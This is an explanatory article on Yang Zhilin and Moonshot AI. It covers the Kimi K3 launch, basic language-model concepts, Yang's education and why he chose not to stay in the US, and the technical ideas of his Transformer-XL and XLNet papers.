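# Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI's path to Kimi K3

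## Moonshot AI, the Kimi models and the terms needed to follow them

Yang Zhilin is a founder and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi series of AI models. He is a native of Shantou in southern China and was born in November 1992. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019 and started Moonshot in 2023. The company's best-known product is Kimi, a chatbot for the web and phones. Moonshot also sells agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Kimi Code writes software, and Kimi Work, a desktop program, produces reports, slides and spreadsheets. Developers can pay to call the models from their own programs, and companies can buy business plans. Zhang Yaqi, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Moonshot was earning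 about $1 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, was then earning about $65 billion, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about $40 billion.

Moonshot drew worldwide attention on 16 July 2026, when it launched Kimi K3. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, meaning one that outsiders can download and run (Moonshot put the files online on 27 July), and it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, a token being a short piece of text, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. Gordon added that many observers had not expected a Chinese laboratory to come so close to the best American models for another six months. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving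 Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* that Arena, a platform that ranks AI systems, put K3 first for front-end coding, the programming of what a user sees on a web page. On 17 July shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and those of the rival Chinese developer Z.ai almost 30%, though a sell-off in chip stocks had begun before K3 appeared. Reporters compared K3 to DeepSeek R1, the open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had unsettled markets in January 2025. Moonshot AI's own launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), placed the model behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

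In China people usually count Moonshot among the "six AI tigers", six start-ups that rose in 2023, when investors were rushing to find a Chinese OpenAI. The technology investor Lingxiao (2026) writes in *AI六小虎的分水岭* that, of the other five, Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, StepFun concentrated on models that handle more than text, Baichuan focused on medicine and 01.AI moved into agents for businesses. The label leaves out some of Moonshot's competitors, including DeepSeek and large firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Acento's *Yang Zhilin, aficionado del rock que fundó la empresa china Moonshot AI*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times profile, some people wondered whether Yang would take Moonshot in the same direction as Baichuan and 01.AI, but after DeepSeek released R1 he turned the company back towards training models.

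### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words, parts of words or Chinese characters. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in that series that training can adjust are called parameters. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

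Training begins with pretraining. The parameters start as random numbers, and the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. The model learns a good deal of grammar and many facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand, because they help with prediction. Moonshot pretrained K2, the model family before K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

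A pretrained model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model makes sixteen attempts, three pass an automatic test, and the training program changes the parameters to make the steps in those three more probable. The method suits coding and mathematics particularly well because a computer can often check the result.

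K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, gives some idea of how much training after pretraining can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more computing power spent on this stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The number of parameters stayed at 2.8 trillion, while the score on the company's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index on the day of its release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

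### Attention, memory and size

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's question, any attached documents, the conversation so far and, for an agent, the record of each step already taken. An agent that works for hours on a large program can quickly fill a short window.

Long windows require a lot of computation because of attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In ordinary attention, the model pairs each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs. Doubling the text to 2,000 tokens roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to about 2 million. At a million tokens, the length of K3's window, each layer that used ordinary attention would have to process about 500 billion pairs.

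Attention also takes up memory. The model stores its results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds a new one. In ordinary attention, this cache grows in proportion to the text, so a long conversation can take up much of a costly chip's memory. The cache can also save money. If a programmer sends the same files again with a new question, the server can reuse the stored results for the unchanged part. Moonshot's prices for K3 reflect this saving, with a million input tokens costing $3.00 when processed afresh and $0.30 when found in the cache. Moonshot designed much of K3 to make long texts cheaper to handle.

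The number of parameters also affects how much computation a model needs. In a conventional model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so a model ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic. A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic for its size because it splits part of each layer into many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The division of labour among experts emerges in training; nobody assigns one to law and another to chemistry. The parameters the model uses for a given token are called its active parameters. K3 has 104 billion of them, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which is less than 4% of the total.

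K3 therefore does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a conventional model with 104 billion parameters. The computers that run it must still hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot chose a four-bit format for most of the parameters. At that size, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes before it processes any text, and Moonshot recommended running it on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips.

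### Open weights and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, users can download, run on their own machines and train further, under a licence that may set conditions. With a closed model such as Claude, users send text to the owner's servers and get text back. Newspapers often call open-weight models open source, but the weights do not include the training data, so an outsider can use and alter the model without being able to rebuild it from the beginning. A model of K3's size is far too large for a home computer, so most people who use it will do so through Moonshot or another company with a data centre.

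That other company is a competitor, which is the commercial difficulty with open weights. Zhang gives the example of GLM 5.3 Flash, which Zhipu released with open weights on 26 August 2026. Within a day, twelve other firms were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among suppliers of the same model. Twenty days after the release, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic there had dropped from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model had grown. K3's licence addresses the same problem by requiring large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

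In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions or tasks, collects the outputs and trains another model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large one's ability. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling Claude, while the Chinese government has called American accusations of this kind groundless.

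### The main Kimi releases

The models below differ in intended purpose as well as size. K2 was the first of them with a trillion parameters, and K2 Thinking added reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active) | Context window | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi chatbot | October 2023 | — | 200,000 Chinese characters | Long documents |
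| k1.5 | January 2025 | — | 128,000 tokens | Reasoning through reinforcement learning |
| K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 128,000 tokens | Open weights; coding and agent tasks |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 256,000 tokens | Reasoning combined with tools |
| K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 256,000 tokens | Images and video; groups of agents |
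| K2.6 | April 2026 | — | — | Longer coding and agent tasks |
| K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1 million tokens | Larger model with cheaper attention |
| K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1 million tokens | K3 with more reinforcement learning |

Moonshot measured its first context windows in Chinese characters, which do not convert exactly into tokens. A September 2025 update to K2 doubled its context window to 256,000 tokens. K2.7 Code, a specialised programming model, came out in June 2026, a month before K3. Moonshot launched its two newest models and released their weights separately. K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's own services on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November.

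### Where the evidence comes from

Moonshot's technical reports, published for K2, K2.5 and K3 among other models, are the fullest source on how the models work. They describe the architecture and training in detail that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer give for their own leading models. Their test results need more caution, because Moonshot chose the tests and the models to compare against. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, limits its main comparison to models that answer without first reasoning at length. That was a fair match for K2, which worked the same way, but it left out the strongest reasoning models of the time. The notes to the K3 launch post disclose that different models ran in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results. On one coding test the choice of harness made little difference to K3, which scored 67.5 in Moonshot's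 own harness and 67.3 in the one behind the official ranking.

Press reports can omit such qualifications. Gordon wrote that K3 had, according to Moonshot, "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. In the launch post, those words refer only to one exercise, speeding up small programs that run on graphics chips. The post shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead on several other tests, including the coding test just mentioned, where it scored 73.0. Tests by government bodies and other outsiders are valuable because Moonshot does not control the questions or the scoring.

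There is less evidence about Yang himself. He rarely gives interviews and has no public social media account, according to Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of a Chinese business news group. Corporate filings give some information about ownership but none about his reasons for decisions. Profile writers have had to rely on older interviews and on people who knew him. Sina's *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026), a reprint of part of Caixin's Chinese profile, takes its account of his upbringing from an interview he gave to a Tsinghua University alumni association.

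Russ Salakhutdinov, Yang Zhilin's former doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon, is one of the few named people to have talked about him publicly since K3. Salakhutdinov knew Yang's work first-hand, but he is also a proud teacher, and he called the model "a huge win for the open-source community". Profiles differ even on simple facts such as Yang's age. The Financial Times piece that Acento carried in August 2026 gives it as 34, while Caixin Global gave it a month later as 33, which fits a birth date of November 1992.

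## Yang's education, his band and the approach from Apple

### Shantou and Tsinghua

Yang grew up in Shantou, a port city in Guangdong province. His parents left most decisions to him, according to Sina's reprint of the Caixin profile, and as a boy he dreamed of becoming a rock star or a wandering poet. He nearly chose the humanities at school. Caixin Global reports that he changed direction when his high school picked him for its informatics olympiad programme. Pupils in these contests write programs to solve problems within a time limit, and at the time a good result could secure a university place. Yang started late, beginning intensive training at 17, according to *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*, the Indian broadcaster NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

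Yang won a first prize, but accounts differ on which competition it was in. The Ukrainian news site Internetua reports in *Китайський ШІ-тигр* (2026) that he won it at the national olympiad and that it earned him direct admission to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other accounts say that he won it in the Guangdong provincial competition, and that he sat the national entrance examination anyway and got the top science mark in Shantou.

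Yang entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermal engineering and moved to computer science in his second year. He has connected the change with a novel by Haruki Murakami. He told the university's computer science alumni association that all he remembered of the book was a brilliant programmer, who made him long to write code late at night and turn technology into something real. Yang had already competed in programming at school, so the change was less sudden than some profiles make it sound. Sina's text also gives a plainer reason, that by his second year computers simply interested him more.

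In the first half of that year he joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist. Tang said that Yang became central to the team within a few weeks. In 2014 Tang recommended him for the university's top scholarship, calling him the best and most gifted student he had seen in recent years. Caixin Global reports that Yang consistently ranked first in his class and got full marks in every programming course. He graduated top of the class in 2015. Tang later co-founded Zhipu and became its chief scientist. Zhipu lost about HK$200 billion in market value when its shares fell after Moonshot launched K3.

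### Splay

At Tsinghua Yang also played the drums and wrote songs for a rock band called Splay. It was named after the splay tree, a data structure that keeps recently used items near the top so that they are quick to find again. The guitarist was Zhou Xinyu, who later co-founded Moonshot with Yang. In 2014 the band's song "Bleeding" won Tsinghua's award for the best original song. That year Yang also wrote the lyrics for another of the band's songs, "Daydream", in which he imagined taking his company public, counting the money and buying a Lamborghini. Caixin Global recalled those lines now that Moonshot is preparing to list in Hong Kong.

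Caixin Global also reports that Yang once solved a difficult mathematical derivation while walking back to his dormitory listening to a favourite song. That story can only have come from Yang, whereas other students could confirm the band's line-up and its prize.

Such stories have helped Moonshot. The Financial Times, as quoted in MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin*, wrote that Yang had built a "mythology" that "helped distinguish Moonshot from China's otherwise austere AI industry". The company has also named meeting rooms after Led Zeppelin, Metallica and Bob Dylan.

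### The doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

Yang moved to Pittsburgh in 2015 to begin his doctorate. One of his two advisers, Salakhutdinov, was also head of AI research at Apple, and the other, William Cohen, was also a principal scientist at Google. Salakhutdinov had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. In an interview on 1 August 2026, Salakhutdinov told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that he hoped he had passed Hinton's research tradition on to Yang (*专访杨植麟美国博导*, 2026).

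Salakhutdinov said in the same interview that most doctoral students in the group arrived with a master's degree or some work experience, while Yang came straight from his first degree. Yang finished his doctorate in four years instead of the usual six. Salakhutdinov thought Yang was possibly one of the best students at Carnegie Mellon at the time. Cohen told the Wall Street Journal that Yang was "sort of like this hotshot from the top school in China". According to NDTV, his professors found that he needed less guidance than others and developed ideas quickly.

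In his thesis, Yang recalls meetings with six fellow students, according to Startmag, an Italian business site. One was Zihang Dai, who worked with him on Transformer-XL and XLNet, Yang's main papers as a student.

During his doctorate, Yang interned at Meta's AI laboratory and at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. He also had an adviser at Apple, so he had contacts at three of the largest American technology companies before he graduated. According to Salakhutdinov, he never looked for a job at any of them. He had already started a company in China with friends, Recurrent AI, and wanted to return to run it.

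### What Apple proposed

Apple's interest in Yang became widely known only after K3. Salakhutdinov's congratulatory message on X led Americans to ask why someone like Yang had not stayed in the United States. Salakhutdinov replied in another post, which Combs quoted at length in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (2026), for the Emirati newspaper The National. He complained of "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about Yang's visa and his reasons for leaving. He said Yang had had several opportunities at American technology companies near the end of his studies, including at Apple, which had an office in Beijing.

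Internetua, citing the post, reports that the Apple executive who asked about Yang reported directly to Tim Cook, then chief executive. The executive wanted to know whether Yang would be willing to join, and Apple was prepared to let him work from Beijing.

Salakhutdinov described the exchange more fully to National Business Daily. XLNet had just set new records on a number of tests, and the executive contacted him to ask whether Yang might want a job. Salakhutdinov replied that Yang had decided to return to China and start a company. The executive said that Apple had an office in Beijing and that Yang could get in touch at any time. Salakhutdinov said nothing would have prevented Yang from joining Apple then if he had wanted to.

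By Salakhutdinov's account, Apple made an inquiry and followed it with an open invitation. He did not mention a job or a salary, which a formal offer to Yang would have specified. He described a conversation with a colleague at Apple in which he answered as Yang's adviser. Apple may also have approached Yang directly, but Salakhutdinov did not say so.

His view that Yang could have had a job at Apple if he had asked still deserves weight, because he ran AI research there and knew what the company was looking for. But he was recalling a conversation from about seven years earlier. The post and the interview agree, but both come from him, so neither independently confirms the other. None of the press accounts quotes Apple, or quotes Yang on what Apple proposed.

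Most of those accounts go further than Salakhutdinov did. The headline of Combs's article attributes to him the claim that Yang had a "job offer", though the article itself mentions only opportunities. A few days later, Zijing Wu wrote about Yang in a Financial Times column, which The Straits Times also published as *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). "Apple wanted him," Wu wrote near the beginning, and Salakhutdinov's account supports that. But later in the column, in both the Arabic version published by Al Bayan and the Chinese one on Ifeng, an Apple executive offers Yang a position in the Beijing office to suit his wish to go home. Salakhutdinov mentioned an office and an invitation to get in touch, but no position.

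Caixin's versions are more cautious. Caixin Global doesn't use the word "offer", but it does say Apple tried to recruit Yang, including for a position in its China operation. The Chinese text that Sina reprinted says Yang turned down Apple's "olive branch", which could mean an inquiry or an offer. National Business Daily used the same phrase to introduce its interview, under a headline about Yang resolutely refusing Apple.

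Other retellings describe a more senior job or additional offers. Internetua first describes an offer of a senior post in which Yang would have reported to Cook's inner circle. A few lines later it gives Salakhutdinov's version, in which the executive who asked the question reports to Cook. The writer seems to have transferred the executive's rank to the job. By late August the American edition of the South Korean newspaper Herald Business had reported that Yang rejected proposals from Apple, Google, Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Wu's column, Yang had interned at Google and Meta and could have done postdoctoral research at MIT or Stanford.

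### The argument over immigration

Within a day of K3's launch, American technology figures were blaming their own government's policies for China's progress. TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blaming state regulation, obstacles to data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed and added that immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent". His quoted remark was about talent in general, but others applied the argument to Yang. Salakhutdinov's post mentions talk about the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, which the government allotted by lottery when there were too many applicants.

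Salakhutdinov rejected this explanation in Yang's case. He wrote that the immigration process could be "quite intimidating and uncertain", even for outstanding graduates of places like Carnegie Mellon, but many of his foreign doctoral students had stayed, and he believed Yang could have too. He told National Business Daily that Yang could have taken a postdoctoral post at a leading university and then become a professor. Salakhutdinov had wanted that career for him, and admitted that his own preferences might have coloured his advice.

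Salakhutdinov is a much better source than Khosla on why Yang left, because he discussed the decision with Yang at the time, while Khosla offered no evidence about Yang. The exchange with Apple also supports Salakhutdinov's side. If immigration trouble had been all that kept Yang from a career at a company like Apple, he could have taken a job in Beijing, which required no American visa, but he went to run his own company instead.

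This doesn't quite settle whether immigration rules played any part. The routes Salakhutdinov listed all led to jobs, but Yang wanted to be a founder. In the version of the column published by Al Bayan, Wu argues that the American visa system was designed for employment and serves founders less well. A graduate in Yang's position might therefore have found it easier to join Google than to start a competitor in California. However, nothing in these accounts indicates that Yang considered starting a company in the United States, and he already had one in China.

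Khosla may still be right about other researchers. Wu cites a Stanford survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, in which 73% said they felt unsafe as academics and 65% worried about hatred or violence against Asians. But Wu puts more emphasis on China's attractions. Several Chinese founders with backgrounds like Yang's said that starting a company was easier at home, where they had more contacts and knew the culture. Some also mentioned a single set of regulations and more skilled people. One entrepreneur thought his company would have been worth at least ten times as much in the United States, but that he had a better chance in China of building what he wanted.

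China has also become less dependent on graduates returning from abroad. Wu reports that the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's models and found that 53.5% had never studied or worked outside China.

Much of this evidence concerns conditions after Yang had made his choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that China's AI industry attracted researchers abroad more strongly than it would have five or ten years earlier. It also listed pandemic travel restrictions, which began in February 2020, among the reasons fewer Chinese researchers came or returned to the United States. In 2019 most Chinese science graduates with American doctorates still preferred to stay in the United States, and Wu describes Yang's return as a bet against the trend.

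### Yang's own reasons

The reason most often reported comes from Salakhutdinov, Yang's adviser, who said Yang told him he "would regret it for the rest of his life" if he didn't at least try to start his own company. Salakhutdinov was surprised and asked Yang to think again, because a start-up carried far more risk than research. "That's not what I would have done in his shoes," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to NDTV.

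Yang answered the point about risk by telling Salakhutdinov that he could try the company first and go back to a university to teach if it failed. Most retellings leave this out. His publications made it a reasonable expectation, so the decision was less of a gamble than the profiles suggest.

Caixin Global gives another motive, Yang's belief that large technology companies were too slow to turn AI research into products. This would explain why neither Apple nor the companies where he had interned tempted him, and it would have applied equally in California and Beijing.

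Yang's public comments have been more patriotic. In March 2026 he told Chinese media that China had spent decades building the best system in the world for training talent. This is better evidence of why he thinks a company like Moonshot can succeed in China than of why he decided to go home in 2019, which is how Internetua presents it. He was speaking about talent training seven years after that decision, as the head of a company that recruits in Beijing.

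A fellow doctoral student remembered Yang saying, more specifically, that with enough money and computing power he could build AI models to compete with those of OpenAI and Google. People are more likely to remember such a statement once it has come true. When Yang left Pittsburgh, he had neither the money nor the computers, but he did have two papers on language models that other researchers were already starting to build on.

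## Transformer-XL and XLNet, Yang's main papers as a student

Yang wrote both papers with the same five co-authors. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang et al., 2019) was about how much earlier text a language model can use. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) was about training a model to use the words on both sides of a gap.

Zihang Dai, of Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain, was joint first author of both papers. He and Yang described their contributions as equal and alternated in being listed first. Yang was first on an earlier paper in 2017, Dai on Transformer-XL and Yang on XLNet. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview with Yang, introduces Yang as first author of both 2019 papers, which overlooks Dai's equal share. The other authors were Salakhutdinov, Yiming Yang and Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, and Quoc Le of Google Brain. The US Office of Naval Research and the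 National Science Foundation helped fund Yang Zhilin's and Salakhutdinov's work on both papers.

Yang had tried several subjects before he settled on language models in 2017. Their main use then was in speech recognition, where they picked the most probable of several transcriptions, he told Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News in a 2024 conversation translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. He began working on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, as an intern at Google in late 2018. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of the Transformer-XL paper on 9 January 2019 and published the code under the account name "kimiyoung". Kimi is Yang's English name, and Moonshot later gave it to its chatbot.

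### The trouble with fixed segments

A transformer is a stack of layers. It starts with a list of numbers for each token, and every layer uses attention to update those lists with information from other tokens. The updated lists are called hidden states. Attention takes so much computation on long texts that developers in 2018 usually cut their training text into segments of a few hundred characters or tokens and trained the model on each one separately.

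This had two drawbacks. The model could not use anything from before the current segment, so if a segment began with "She resigned the next day", the model had no access to the woman's name in the previous sentence. The text was also cut at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence, and the model had to predict the first few tokens of each segment with almost no context. Dai and colleagues called the second problem context fragmentation. Google Research's blog post about the work, *Transformer-XL*, noted that it does harm even in short texts, where distant words hardly matter.

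Testing such a model was also slow. To give each prediction as much context as possible, testers moved the segment forward one token at a time and recomputed everything in it at each step.

### How Transformer-XL carries text forward

Transformer-XL also processes text in segments, but it keeps the hidden states from the previous one. At each layer it joins the stored states to those of the current segment, and the new tokens can attend to both. In symbols, the combined states are

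$$\tilde{h}_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}(h_{\tau}^{\,n-1}) \circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\,\right]$$

where $h$ stands for hidden states, $n-1$ is the layer below the one the model is computing, $\tau$ is the number of the previous segment, and the circle means joining two sequences end to end. SG, or stop-gradient, means that training treats the stored states as fixed. The model learns to use them, but the training program doesn't go back through the old segment to work out how its states should have been different, which would take far more memory and computation.

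Although the model stores only one previous segment, it can use information from earlier ones. Suppose a three-layer model has processed the four-token segments A, B and C and is now on D. In the first layer, the tokens in D attend to the original tokens of C. In the second, they attend to C's first-layer states, which contain information from B. In the third, they attend to C's second-layer states, which contain information from B's first-layer states and, through them, from A. The three layers therefore reach back three segments, or 12 tokens, before the start of D.

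The maximum reach is proportional to the number of layers times the segment length. Dai and colleagues' largest character-level model had 24 layers, each of which could look back 784 characters, so information could in principle travel about 18,800 characters. Reach also grows with depth in other models whose attention has a limited window. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) gives the rule that if one layer covers $n$ tokens, two layers cover $2n-1$, because the two windows share a token. However, a model may make little use of information that has passed through many layers.

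### Why the model had to count distances

Reusing old states made token positions ambiguous. Attention does not account for word order by itself, so the original transformer added a code for each token's position in its segment. The first tokens of segments C and D would both carry the code for position 1, so a model attending to both segments together would have no information about which of the two came earlier.

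Dai and colleagues replaced these codes with relative positions. When a token attends to an earlier one, the model uses the distance between them, which stays correct across the boundary between segments. The score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ has four parts:

$$A_{i,j} = \underbrace{E_{x_i}^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_{k,E}E_{x_j}}_{(a)} + \underbrace{E_{x_i}^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_{k,R}R_{i-j}}_{(b)} + \underbrace{u^{\top}W_{k,E}E_{x_j}}_{(c)} + \underbrace{v^{\top}W_{k,R}R_{i-j}}_{(d)}$$

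Here $E_{x_i}$ and $E_{x_j}$ are the lists of numbers for the two tokens, and $R_{i-j}$ is a fixed list that represents the distance between them. The $W$ tables and the lists $u$ and $v$ are parameters. Higher layers use hidden states instead of $E$.

- Term (a) compares the content of the two tokens. A pronoun might score highly with a person's name, for example.
- Term (b) depends on the current token and the distance. Some words might depend mostly on the word just before them.
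- Term (c) depends only on the earlier token, and lets the model give some words more attention whatever the current token is.
- Term (d) depends only on the distance, so the model can learn a general preference for nearby text.

Other researchers had already used relative positions in translation and music, but a formula from 2018 had only the first two terms. Dai and colleagues also built $R$ from fixed sine waves instead of learning a separate entry for each distance. This let a model use a longer memory in testing than in training. One of their models, trained on segments of 128 tokens, still improved when they let it attend to 640.

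### What the Transformer-XL tests found

The main tests measured how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For whole words, the usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. WikiText-103 is a collection of 28,000 Wikipedia articles averaging 3,600 tokens, long enough for distant context to help. Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 18.3 on it, compared with 20.5 for the best earlier model, which was about the same size.

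The largest Transformer-XL needed 0.99 bits per character to encode enwik8, a set of raw Wikipedia text. The previous best was 1.06. A smaller version matched that older score with 41 million parameters instead of 235 million, which is stronger evidence for the design because size can't explain the result.

Dai and colleagues also used the One Billion Word data set, whose sentences are shuffled, to separate the two problems with segments. Distant context is useless there, so any benefit from stored states had to come from restoring nearby context lost where the text was cut. The stored states lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, which means some of Transformer-XL's advantage did not come from long memory.

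The Transformer-XL paper introduced its own measure of how much context a model could use. The measure is the length beyond which adding more text no longer brings a worthwhile improvement over the best short-context model. By this measure, the larger Transformer-XL used about 900 words of context, while the best recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, used 500. A smaller Transformer-XL used 700 words and an ordinary transformer 128, which is the source of the paper's headline claim of a 450% improvement over transformers. But the segment length in that experiment was also 128, so the ordinary transformer could not have scored higher.

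In evaluation, Transformer-XL was up to 1,874 times faster than the model it was compared with when each prediction could draw on 3,800 characters, and 363 times faster with 800. The gap was so large because the other model recomputed its whole window for every character. These figures don't measure training speed.

### What BERT could not learn

XLNet was a response to BERT, a model Google had released in 2018. BERT was designed for tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, not for continuing text. Its training program picked 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and had the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. Developers then trained it further for a particular task. It did better at such tasks than models that had learned only from the words to the left.

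Yang and colleagues explained the difference with the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead". Unlike BERT, which uses the words on both sides, a left-to-right model computes its states for "Thom Yorke" before it reaches "Radiohead", so those states don't indicate that he is the answer to a question about the band's singer.

But they identified two weaknesses in BERT's method. BERT pretrains on texts containing the mask marker, which never appears in the texts people later give it. It also predicts each hidden word separately. If the training program hides the first two words of "New York is a city", BERT learns to predict both "New" and "York" from "is a city", but it gets no practice in using "New" to predict "York".

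### Prediction in random order

XLNet hides words without a marker by changing the order in which the model predicts them. Take the four-word sentence "Yang played the drums" and the order 3, 2, 4, 1. The model first predicts "the" without seeing any other word. It then predicts "played" from "the", "drums" from "played" and "the", and "Yang" from the other three. The words keep their places in the sentence, and the model receives each word's position.

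Four words have 24 possible orders, and the training program draws one at random each time. Over many sentences, the model gets practice at predicting words from the left, from the right and from both sides. The training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Z_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\theta}\left(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_{<t}}\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $z$ is an order drawn at random from $Z_T$, the set of all possible orders. At step $t$ the model predicts the token at position $z_t$ from the tokens that came earlier in that order. Training makes the correct tokens as probable as possible on average. In the New York example, an order that puts "New" before "York" makes the model use the first to predict the second.

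An ordinary transformer can't be trained this way without a change. Once it has "the", the next word to predict might be "played" in position 2 or "drums" in position 4. It would make the same prediction in both cases because its input would be the same. The input must therefore include the position being predicted, but not the word there. That word must be included a step later, when the model predicts another one.

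Yang and colleagues solved this by computing two states for each position, a method they called two-stream attention. The model predicts the word at a position from the query state, which contains the position and the words already known. The content state also includes the word itself, so later predictions can draw on it. After pretraining, developers can drop the query states and use the rest as a normal Transformer-XL.

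Random orders also made training harder, because the model had little context for predicting the first tokens in each order. It therefore predicted only about the last sixth of them. XLNet took its stored segments, relative positions and part of its name from Transformer-XL.

### How much of the gain came from the method

Yang and colleagues reported that XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, including reading comprehension, judging the sentiment of reviews and ranking documents. But the full XLNet had trained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT. The first version of the paper included a comparison on equal data only for the smaller "base" models, according to KDnuggets' *XLNet Outperforms BERT on Several NLP Tasks* (2019).

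In July 2019, a month after XLNet appeared, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington challenged its result in *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019). They kept BERT's masked-word method but trained the model for longer, in larger batches and on more text. They also dropped a secondary training task and varied which words they hid. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained" and could match or exceed every model published after it. RoBERTa averaged 88.5 on GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, compared with 88.4 for XLNet.

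The table compares the large models in this dispute. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage or recognise that there isn't one. MNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence supports or contradicts another, and SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive. The first five rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the last comes from the final version of the XLNet paper. The number of training sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

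| Model | Text | Training sequences | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet, books and Wikipedia only | 13 GB | 256 million | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia only | 16 GB | about 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| XLNet, first full version | 126 GB | about 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, full version | 160 GB | about 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
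| XLNet, final version | 158 GB | about 4 billion | 90.6 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

Using the same books and Wikipedia articles, the better-trained BERT beat XLNet on two of the three tests, but it had processed about three times as many sequences. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might also improve with more tuning.

Yang and colleagues answered by training a large XLNet on the same text and with the same settings as BERT, then comparing it with the best of three BERT versions. XLNet scored higher on all 11 data sets, by between 0.4 points on SST-2 and 7.2 on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. They also retrained the full XLNet with RoBERTa's settings and a similar amount of text, using 512 of Google's AI chips for five and a half days. This version beat RoBERTa on most tests. The two teams had used different collections of text, so the data may explain part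 of the remaining difference.

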